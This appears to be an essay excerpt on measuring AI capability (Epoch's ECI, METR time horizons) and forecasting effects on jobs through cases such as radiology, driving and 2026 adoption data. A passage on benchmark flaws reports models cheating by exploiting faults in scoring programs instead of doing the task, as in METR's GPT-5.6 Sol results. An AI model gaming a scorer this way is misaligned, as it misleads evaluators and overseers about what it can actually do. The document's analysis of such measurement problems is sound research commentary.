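Examiners have a similar problem when students sit different papers. If enough students sit more than one paper, the examiners can work out which papers were harder and compare everybody. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method, called item response theory, to AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

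$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI), and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly the score rises with capability.

A computer estimates all three sets of numbers together. Suppose model A gets 90% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one, and model B, which took only the hard test, gets 50%. B must be more capable than A, so it would probably have got more than 90% on the easy test. With many overlapping results, the same reasoning can be used to compare models that never took the same test. The original version, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing.

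The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so newer models don't automatically score higher. The scale is arbitrary, as with Elo ratings. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two values set the scale for all other scores.

For a worked reading, take GPT-5's 150 and two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. The expected scores are

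$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.21\times 4.6}}\approx 72\%\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.08\times 4.6}}\approx 59\%.$$

A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more to do the same on WeirdML. ARC-AGI, the steeper benchmark, separates models of similar ability well but saturates sooner.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with a score of 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 held the record with 174, a score that *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. By the formula, the eight-point difference corresponds to about one percentage point on ARC-AGI and seven on WeirdML.

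### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures them in units of time, which are easier to picture. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it has a 50% chance of completing.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They fit a curve for each model, in which the chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$ is

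$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}.$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ is how sharply the success rate falls each time the task doubles in length. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-5 has a horizon of 214 minutes. If $\beta$ is 0.6, GPT-5 should succeed at about 75% of one-hour tasks and 21% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its success rate should reach 80% only on tasks of up to about 43 minutes, so the horizon relevant to a user who needs reliable work is much shorter than 214 minutes.

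| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

(The first four values come from METR's January 2026 table. A correction that March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.)

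From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled almost six times in 29 months, or about once every five months. A model with a 16-hour horizon may finish a task in far less time, or fail in the first few minutes, because the horizon doesn't measure how long the model works.

### Why the scores rise together

Both measures assume that a model's ability can be roughly described by one number. This assumption has a good deal of support. Ho and colleagues' formula uses only one capability number per model, yet it accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

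Other researchers have looked for a common factor by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If eight benchmarks all had a correlation of 0.77 with one another, for example, the first component would capture

$$\frac{1+7\times 0.77}{8}\approx 80\%.$$

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed the scores of dozens of public language models on eight standard benchmarks. The first principal component captured about 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together captured 97%. If the benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would capture only an eighth. Within each family of models, the components rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The researchers could also predict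 GPT-4's performance as an agent, working through a task in several steps, from its results on simpler tests.

One factor is not always enough. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) needed three to explain the results of 29 models on 27 tasks, and named them reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Greg Burnham found two factors in Epoch AI's data. The first is close to the ECI. The second, which he called "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a pattern common among Anthropic's Claude models.

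Nobody could have done such a study with the narrow systems of 2016. Measuring the correlation between Go and image recognition requires systems with scores on both, and AlphaGo could not label photographs. Filling in the missing scores with zeros would have made the correlation negative, because the best Go programs would have had the lowest image recognition scores.

The ECI formula fails on narrow systems for the same reason. Adding 50 points to the capability of every Go program and to the difficulty of every Go test would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Because no system links the Go tests to the photograph tests, we can't tell from the data whether AlphaGo was more capable than ResNet. In this respect, general-purpose models gave forecasters a new kind of evidence that the 2017 tables could not have provided, however many results EFF had collected.

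The correlation has at least two possible explanations, though. A model may be good at both mathematics and coding because it has one ability that helps with both, or because its developer had enough money to buy training data for each. If every company spends more on both subjects each year, the scores will rise together even if training on one doesn't improve the other. The two explanations imply different results on a task that nobody has trained for, but we can't tell which is right from a correlation between well-known benchmarks.

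The benchmarks also cover only tasks that people have found a way to score, and they mostly miss the ability to learn on the job. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) for July introduces EBR-bench, which tests whether models improve over repeated attempts at a complex board game, and reports that they struggle to do so. A single test can't show how general this weakness is, but a model could have it despite a very high ECI.

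### Wrong answers, cheating and other old problems

Combining benchmarks doesn't correct the errors in them. SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing real software and has 500 problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16% of the whole benchmark. If those tests rejected every solution from a model that had never seen the answers, that model could score at most 84%. Reaching the 88% that forecasters had expected for the end of 2025 would then have required remembering some of the answers.

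Models may have had that help. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This exposure raises scores, while the faulty tests lower them. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Harder benchmarks can also contain many errors. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, it dealt with errors in 42% of the problems.

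The index by Ho and colleagues also has the weighting problem found in EFF's tables. They point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the index, even though every model's answers would stay the same.

METR's human baseline, like ImageNet's, depends on which people are measured. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a piece of software as the people who maintained it. A horizon measured in the maintainers' time would be shorter by the same factor, or 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. At one doubling every four months, models would reach any given horizon 9 to 17 months later. The growth rate would change much less, provided that the factor is similar for short and long tasks.

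A more urgent problem is that METR is running out of long tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, it needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. *Time Horizon 1.1* has 228 tasks, only 31 of which take people more than eight hours. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, so Mythos Preview's result is only a lower limit. Adding long tasks is expensive because somebody has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one.

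Models also cheat, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR's June 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol include three time horizons, one for each way of scoring cheating, and METR does not regard them as robust. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if those attempts are left out and 70% if they count as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so it would be shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

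The ECI has a different problem with very high scores. A perfect score would imply infinite capability, so Epoch AI treats 100% as 99.9%. On ARC-AGI alone, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, compared with 22 points for 99%. Other benchmarks limit the effect, but Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, argues that the choice still affects the results. The current index gives a range of plausible values for each model. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, considers these ranges better justified than the earlier estimates of uncertainty.

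### Differences between kinds of task

A single number also hides where a model is strong. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind Astra overall but scored higher in software engineering, at 167. At the recent pace of about 15 ECI points a year, the six-point gap between Astra's two scores equals nearly five months of progress.

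These separate scores can't show which subject is improving faster. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a mathematics score of 160 means the model does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. If all models improved twice as fast at mathematics as at everything else, the typical model would too, so the scores would not show the difference.

Time horizons vary far more across domains. In 2025 METR applied its method to other benchmarks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*. Horizons for operating a computer by sight, clicking on buttons and menus, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and mathematics. At one doubling every four months, that is a lag of about two years. Most of the horizons were growing at roughly similar rates, but self-driving improved much more slowly. A forecaster therefore can't simply use the software figure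 to predict progress in office work or driving.

### A general trend or another Elo rating

Some forecasters think these measures track general ability well enough to extrapolate. Their best evidence is that the two measures agree. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability scores and the logarithm of METR's time horizons on 60% of the models that had both, then tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. METR's tasks differ from most of those in the index, so this is a fair test of whether the score predicts performance on new kinds of tasks.

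The trend has also been fairly steady. Extending the line in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, because reasoning models arrived just then. Ho and colleagues extended it from October 2025 and predicted a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. (Their formula converts their predicted capability into about 1,900 hours, close to a full working year, so these seem to be round-the-clock weeks, and even then the figures don't quite agree.) They call the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. They estimate that if training compute stopped growing, better algorithms would still add about 0.3 units a year, compared with the current 0.55, but anything from 0.1 to 0.5 is possible.

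Sceptics compare such measures to AlphaGo's Elo rating, which rose very quickly between 2015 and 2017. Extending that trend would not have shown when machines would be able to write an essay. Sceptics argue that the benchmarks also measure a single skill, though one broader than playing Go. That skill is solving clearly stated problems on a computer when a program can check the answer, and companies can train for it directly. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and that the index may then overestimate their models. It sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more.

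Agreement between measures may be weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI reports that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that a shared fault in measurement could explain both, because people choose benchmarks with current models in mind. The statistical evidence for a sudden change is also weak. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

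A model's score on one set of benchmarks predicts its results on many others, whereas AlphaGo's Go rating predicted nothing about any other task. The comparison with Elo is therefore too harsh if it means that these scores are just as narrow. A milder version of the objection still holds, because all of this evidence comes from tasks that are easy to set and score, and a model with a high average can still fail completely elsewhere. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so when it was first tested on ARC-AGI-3, although GPT-6 Astra did much better six months later.

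The measures have now reached a point where they can't easily check each other. When Epoch AI launched its index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Claude Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, so this rule gives it a horizon of

$$214\times 2^{24/5}\approx 6{,}000\text{ minutes},$$

or about 100 hours. This is two and a half weeks of skilled work, and six times the longest horizon that METR's tasks can reliably measure.

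## From what systems can do to changes in work and the economy

Even an accurate measure of what a model can do doesn't show whether anyone will lose a job because of it. Economists have tried to connect the two by comparing lists of what machines can do with lists of what each occupation requires.

### Frey and Osborne's 47%

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within "a decade or two". They started from the systems that existed in 2013, including Google's driverless cars, IBM's Watson, which was helping cancer doctors, and programs that searched legal documents. From these they concluded that machines could already do almost any task for which someone could collect enough data, with three exceptions that they called bottlenecks: perception and manipulation (such as handling irregular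 objects in a cluttered room), creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

In "The Future of Employment" (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne worked with a group of machine learning researchers to pick 70 occupations they felt sure about. They labelled each occupation 1 if machines could do all of its tasks and 0 if not. They then took nine ratings for every occupation from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what jobs involve. The ratings cover bottlenecks to automation, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They trained a classifier on the 70 labelled occupations and applied it to all 702 in their data.

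The classifier turns an occupation's nine ratings $x$ into a single number $f(x)$, and then into a probability:

$$P(\text{automatable})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-f(x)}}.$$

Taxi drivers got a probability of 89%, which corresponds to an $f$ of about 2.1. Physicians and surgeons got 0.42%, or an $f$ of about −5.5. The Gaussian process used to find $f$ assumes that occupations with similar ratings have similar values of $f$, but doesn't require the relationship between ratings and $f$ to be linear. Occupations with a probability above 70% counted as high risk and accounted for 47% of the 138 million jobs covered, or about 65 million.

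To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it rank the other half, and repeated this with 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not, it ranked the first as more automatable about 89% of the time. This shows that the experts' labels were consistent with the nine ratings, but not that the labels were right, which nobody could check in 2013. The classifier's results also conflicted with some of the labels. The experts had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the classifier gave them a 94% probability of being automatable, which put more than two million jobs in the high-risk group.

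Frey and Osborne wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs would disappear, although people often quote their 47% figure as a forecast of job losses. The figure also depends on treating each occupation as a unit. In 2016 Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn instead used surveys of individual workers' tasks, which vary a good deal within an occupation, and put only 9% of American jobs at high risk.

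Employment has grown since 2013, and a 2021 OECD study by Georgieff and Milanez found growth in all 21 countries it covered. Using a related measure of risk, the study also found that employment in high-risk occupations grew by 6% between 2012 and 2019, compared with 18% in low-risk ones. So this kind of score had some value for predicting which occupations would grow slowly, but very little for predicting mass unemployment.

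The bottlenecks have been worse predictors. Frey and Osborne expected machines to take over transport, office and factory work first and, after a slowdown, creative and social work. They put the probability of automation at 3.8% for writers, 8.2% for graphic designers and 4.2% for developers of software applications. Language models and image generators can now do a substantial part of all three jobs, while robots still struggle to fold laundry. Of the three bottlenecks, only perception and manipulation has held up well.

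### Scoring exposure to AI

Ed Felten, who had argued for measuring chess progress in Elo points, helped develop a different approach. In *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) examined how closely the abilities each occupation requires are related to what AI can do, without assuming that AI would replace anyone.

They took ten AI applications from the EFF's progress tables, including image recognition, translation and abstract strategy games such as chess and Go. O\*NET describes every occupation by 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension and static strength. Online gig workers answered survey questions about how each application related to each ability, which gave a score $x_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for application $i$ and ability $j$. Adding up the ten scores gives the ability's exposure:

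$$A_j=\sum_{i=1}^{10}x_{ij}.$$

An occupation's exposure is the average of these over its abilities, weighted by how much the occupation uses each one:

$$\text{exposure}_k=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52}A_j L_{jk}I_{jk}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52}L_{jk}I_{jk}}.$$

$L_{jk}$ is the level of ability $j$ that occupation $k$ needs and $I_{jk}$ is the ability's importance, each divided by its maximum.

For a simplified example, take chief executives and only three abilities. O\*NET gives oral comprehension an importance of 4.5 out of 5 and a level of 4.88 out of 7, so its weight is $0.90\times0.70\approx0.63$. Oral expression also comes to about 0.63. Static strength has a level of zero, so its weight is zero. If the exposures of the three abilities were 6, 5 and 1 (made-up numbers), the chief executive's score would be

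$$\frac{0.63\times6+0.63\times5+0\times1}{0.63+0.63+0}=5.5.$$

Dividing by the total weight greatly changes the scores of some occupations. Surgeons need so many abilities that their undivided total was the third highest, at 3.28 standard deviations above the mean. After the division, their score was almost exactly average because much of their work depends on steady hands. Physicists, who rely mostly on reasoning, started just below surgeons and stayed well above average.

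The two methods give very different pictures of some occupations. The exposure ranks in the table are out of 774.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Exposure according to Felten and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants and auditors | 94% | 8th highest |
| Mathematicians | 4.7% | 9th highest |
| Clinical, counselling and school psychologists | 0.47% | 12th highest |
| Surgeons | 0.42% (with physicians) | About average |
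| Roofers | 90% | 20th lowest |
| Dancers | 13% | Lowest |

For mathematicians and roofers, the exposure scores have been the better guide to where AI would be useful, which is more impressive because they were published before ChatGPT. But the formula does not include how well AI performs. An application counts if the EFF had recorded progress in it since 2010, so an image recognizer with a 28% error rate and one with a 2% error rate would produce the same exposure. The scores therefore indicate where AI might matter but can't be used to estimate when.

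High exposure can also be good for workers. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025) separates exposure that supplements a worker's job from exposure in which AI does the work. It finds a marginally positive effect on income overall, which may depend on how workplaces use AI. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds a measure of how demanding the AI-related parts of each job are, since AI may replace workers who need an ability at a basic level but only assist those who need it at an expert level.

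Economists have used the exposure scores to look for job losses. One group matched the scores to online job advertisements from the 2010s and found that exposed workplaces had cut hiring for positions that didn't involve AI, but that employment and wages had not grown more slowly in exposed occupations and industries. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs*, looked again after ChatGPT's release and found little sign that AI had raised unemployment among the most exposed workers.

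### Radiology

Radiologists' work looked easy to automate in 2016. Their best-known task is recognising things in images, and ResNet had just beaten a practised person at labelling photographs. That year Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. According to The New Republic, he said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten.

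Neural networks soon got good results on medical images. In 2017 a Stanford team reported that its network CheXNet was better than the average of four radiologists at detecting pneumonia in 420 chest X-rays. But the radiologists did not have the patients' histories, and pneumonia is one of a great many things a radiologist may have to notice.

A good test result can also turn into a poor tool when the disease is rare. Suppose a program correctly classifies 90% of scans with a disease and 90% of scans without it, and the test set is half and half. Then 90% of its alarms are right. In a clinic where 50 of 10,000 patients have the disease, the same program finds 45 of them but also raises 995 false alarms, so only

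$$\frac{45}{45+995}\approx4\%$$

of its alarms are right, and somebody has to check all 1,040.

The ten years have now passed, and radiologists are doing well. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that American radiologists had an average salary of $571,000 in 2025 and that demand for them is growing. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a government projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

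Hospitals have not ignored AI. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than a thousand AI medical devices, most of them for radiology. In The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic describes a tool she helped develop that saves her 15 to 30 minutes per kidney image. That is a large saving on one kind of examination, but gains across the profession are mixed, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026). One radiologist in that article compares medical AI today to self-driving cars in 2010.

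The other tasks in the job explain much of the result. The economist Joshua Gans heard Hinton's talk and found it compelling at the time. In Gans, in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, he lists five roles that he and his co-authors later concluded would stay with people for some time, among them choosing which image to take, guiding procedures as they happen, and overruling the machine. If reading images takes a fraction $s$ of working time and AI makes it $k$ times as fast, total output per radiologist rises by a factor of

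$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}.$$

With $s=0.4$, doubling the reading speed raises output by 25%. Even instant reading would raise it by only 67%, because the other 60% of the work takes as long as before. An ageing population needs more scans, so extra demand can absorb a gain of that size without any radiologist losing a job.

Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a reasonable defence of the technical forecast, but it doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists, which also assumed that a machine better at reading images would leave them with too little to do. The mistake could also have done harm. The New Republic's writer, a doctor in training, knows people who chose other careers because of such predictions, and a country that stops training radiologists needs many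 years to replace them.

### Driving

The famous mistake about driving was to underestimate computers. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used the left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of what computers couldn't do. They found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce a driver's behaviour, in a passage that Frey and Osborne quote.

The evidence at the time supported Levy and Murnane's doubts about self-driving cars. In March 2004, the American military research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across about 140 miles of desert, and the best of them travelled a little over seven miles. But six years later, Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Levy and Murnane may well have been right that nobody could write down the rules for driving, but they were wrong to assume that somebody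 had to. Engineers could instead train parts of the system on examples and give it detailed maps of the roads.

The success of these prototypes led to overconfidence. General Motors planned a robotaxi service in large cities for 2019, and in April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

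By the spring of 2025 Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week, and it has opened in more cities since. Baidu reported a similar number of driverless rides in China that autumn. Both services are small compared with Uber, which handled about 3 billion trips and deliveries in the first quarter of 2025, or roughly 230 million a week, over 900 times Waymo's total. Robotaxis have shown that machines can drive in traffic, but they have not yet had much effect on how many people drive for a living.

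How wrong Levy and Murnane were therefore depends on the question being asked. Anyone who concluded from their work in 2004 that no driverless taxi service would operate within ten years was right, but someone planning a forty-year career would have been badly misled. Hinton's forecast has the opposite pattern. It was most useful to people who wanted to know which tools hospitals would buy and least useful to anyone choosing a profession.

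### Tasks that take less than a second

Andrew Ng meant his one-second rule for mental tasks to help managers find work for AI to do. It was a good guide to individual judgements. Machines can now recognise faces, transcribe short phrases and filter abusive posts.

As a guide to jobs it has two problems. Much work consists of long chains of quick judgements, and the rule ignores how reliable each one has to be. Suppose driving requires one judgement a second and a system gets 99.99% of them right, far better than any recognizer ever did on ImageNet. The chance of an hour without a mistake is

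$$0.9999^{3600}\approx70\%,$$

so it makes at least one in about three of every ten hours. Most mistakes on the road are harmless, but a company can't run a taxi service on that basis unless other parts of the system catch the rest. Ng himself included deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian among his examples, and warned that such tasks usually belong to a larger process.

The rule's other problem is that many readers took it to mean that tasks needing longer thought were safe from automation. Ng didn't claim this, and it has turned out to be false. Language models write essays and fix software, which take people minutes or hours. METR's time horizon improves on the rule because it gives a success rate and researchers can update the cut-off. In 2026 that cut-off is at least 16 hours for software tasks. Some physical actions that take people a second, such as picking a sock out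 of a pile, are still hard for robots.

### What has to happen after a good test score

Radiology and driving ran into many of the same obstacles, including reliability, though to different degrees. Rare cases are a separate difficulty because a system may work well for months before it encounters one, and the developer needs a very large amount of experience to measure how the system handles them.

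Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how much in *Driving to Safety* (2016). About 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. If a driverless fleet were exactly as dangerous, the chance of covering $n$ miles without a death would be about $e^{-1.09\times10^{-8}n}$. To show with 95% confidence that the fleet is safer, this has to fall to 5% with no deaths so far, which requires

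$$n=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx275\text{ million miles}.$$

Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles only in 2025. Its safety studies could reach firm conclusions before then because they count injuries, which are much more common than deaths. A program that writes advertising copy needs no such evidence, which is one reason it can go from testing to use so much faster.

A system that works may still cost too much to use. The radiologist in Issue Number One had heard that early self-driving cars needed twice as many people as ordinary ones, which would double the labour in each ride. If one remote assistant can look after 20 cars, labour falls by 95%, but the operator still has to pay for sensors, maps, cleaning and charging. Whether automation saves money also depends on wages. Frey and Osborne point out that cotton spinning was first mechanised in Britain partly because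 British workers were expensive, and the same machine might not have paid for itself elsewhere.

Regulation and liability decide who may use a system and who pays when it fails. A hospital usually needs a doctor to sign a report even if a program drafted it, and Cruise's case shows how quickly a regulator can end a service after an accident. People whose work is at stake may also resist. Frey and Osborne describe how Queen Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent for the knitting machine he invented in 1589 because it would put her subjects out of work. They also mention a £12.7 billion British project for electronic patient records, which the government scrapped in 2011 after doctors opposed it.

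Reorganising work is often the slowest step, but it can make a limited machine far more useful. In the 19th century, two craftsmen needed 118 hours of labour to make a plough. A factory needed 3.75, because it divided the job into 97 tasks and used steam power for most of them. No machine of the time could make a plough the way a craftsman did. Similarly, Kiva Systems' warehouse robots couldn't find their way around by sight, so the company stuck bar codes on the floor. A forecaster who asks only whether a machine can do a job the way people do it now will miss such changes and may be too pessimistic.

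### Games and useful work

Some sceptics argue that forecasts of rapid progress have come true for games and tests, while forecasts that AI would drive cars or take over factory work have mostly failed. Besides Cruise, they can point to Rethink Robotics, which closed in 2018. Frey and Osborne had used its adaptable factory robot, Baxter, as an example in 2013. A plausible reason for the difference is that games offer free practice, an exact score and no legal liability, so a program that plays well faces no further obstacles.

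Suppose a technology must overcome six obstacles of the kind described above, and has an 80% chance of overcoming each within ten years. If the obstacles are independent, the chance of overcoming all six in that time is $0.8^6\approx26\%$. A forecast that considered only the first obstacle, performance, would put the chance at 80%.

People who expect faster change answer that general-purpose models can be put to use sooner than narrow systems. Waymo spent more than fifteen years on one task, but a firm that wants a language model to summarise contracts can try it the same afternoon, on computers it already owns, with the cost of training the model spread over millions of other users. Many of the tasks are done on a screen, where a person can check the result before it does harm. Progress on one obstacle now also reduces others, because a more reliable model needs less checking, which lowers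 the cost and makes regulators and customers more willing to accept it.

Sales support this view. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had nearly twice the revenue forecasters had expected. Sceptics reply that revenue shows only that people will pay for something, since video games also earn a great deal of money without making anyone's work faster.

Direct measurements of work are better evidence, but the early ones conflict. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that an AI assistant helped about 5,000 customer-support agents solve 15% more problems per hour, with the largest gains for beginners. In a randomised trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Both results are probably right for the people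 studied. Beginners gained from advice that experts didn't need, and the programmers lost time checking and correcting the AI's work.

### Adoption, output and employment in 2026

The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau survey figures in the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. At that rate, about six points a year, half of American firms would use AI by about 2031. Large companies are further along. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40% of those with revenue above $1 billion are expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

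General-purpose models should change software development sooner than other work, because it is digital and programs can test much of it automatically. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan published in September 2026, find that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Much of the extra coding therefore did not lead to software that people wanted. Developers still need time to decide what to build, test it and find customers, just as radiologists still need time for work other than reading scans.

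This evidence fits neither view completely. The 30% rise in releases clearly shows that AI can succeed at more than games. But releases rose only a sixth as much as coding activity, so a forecaster who assumed that useful output had risen as much as coding activity would have overestimated the increase by a factor of six.

Employment has changed least overall, with a worrying exception among young workers. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported no widespread displacement, but found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. AI could plausibly affect young people first, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, and beginners do more of the simple, well-defined tasks that models are good at. The earlier study of job advertisements found the same kind of change in hiring but no effect on total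 employment.

AI may not have caused the whole gap. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back when interest rates rose, and many of their entry-level jobs are also highly exposed to AI. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether the gap also appears in exposed occupations outside the technology industry, and whether it keeps growing as models improve after technology hiring has recovered.
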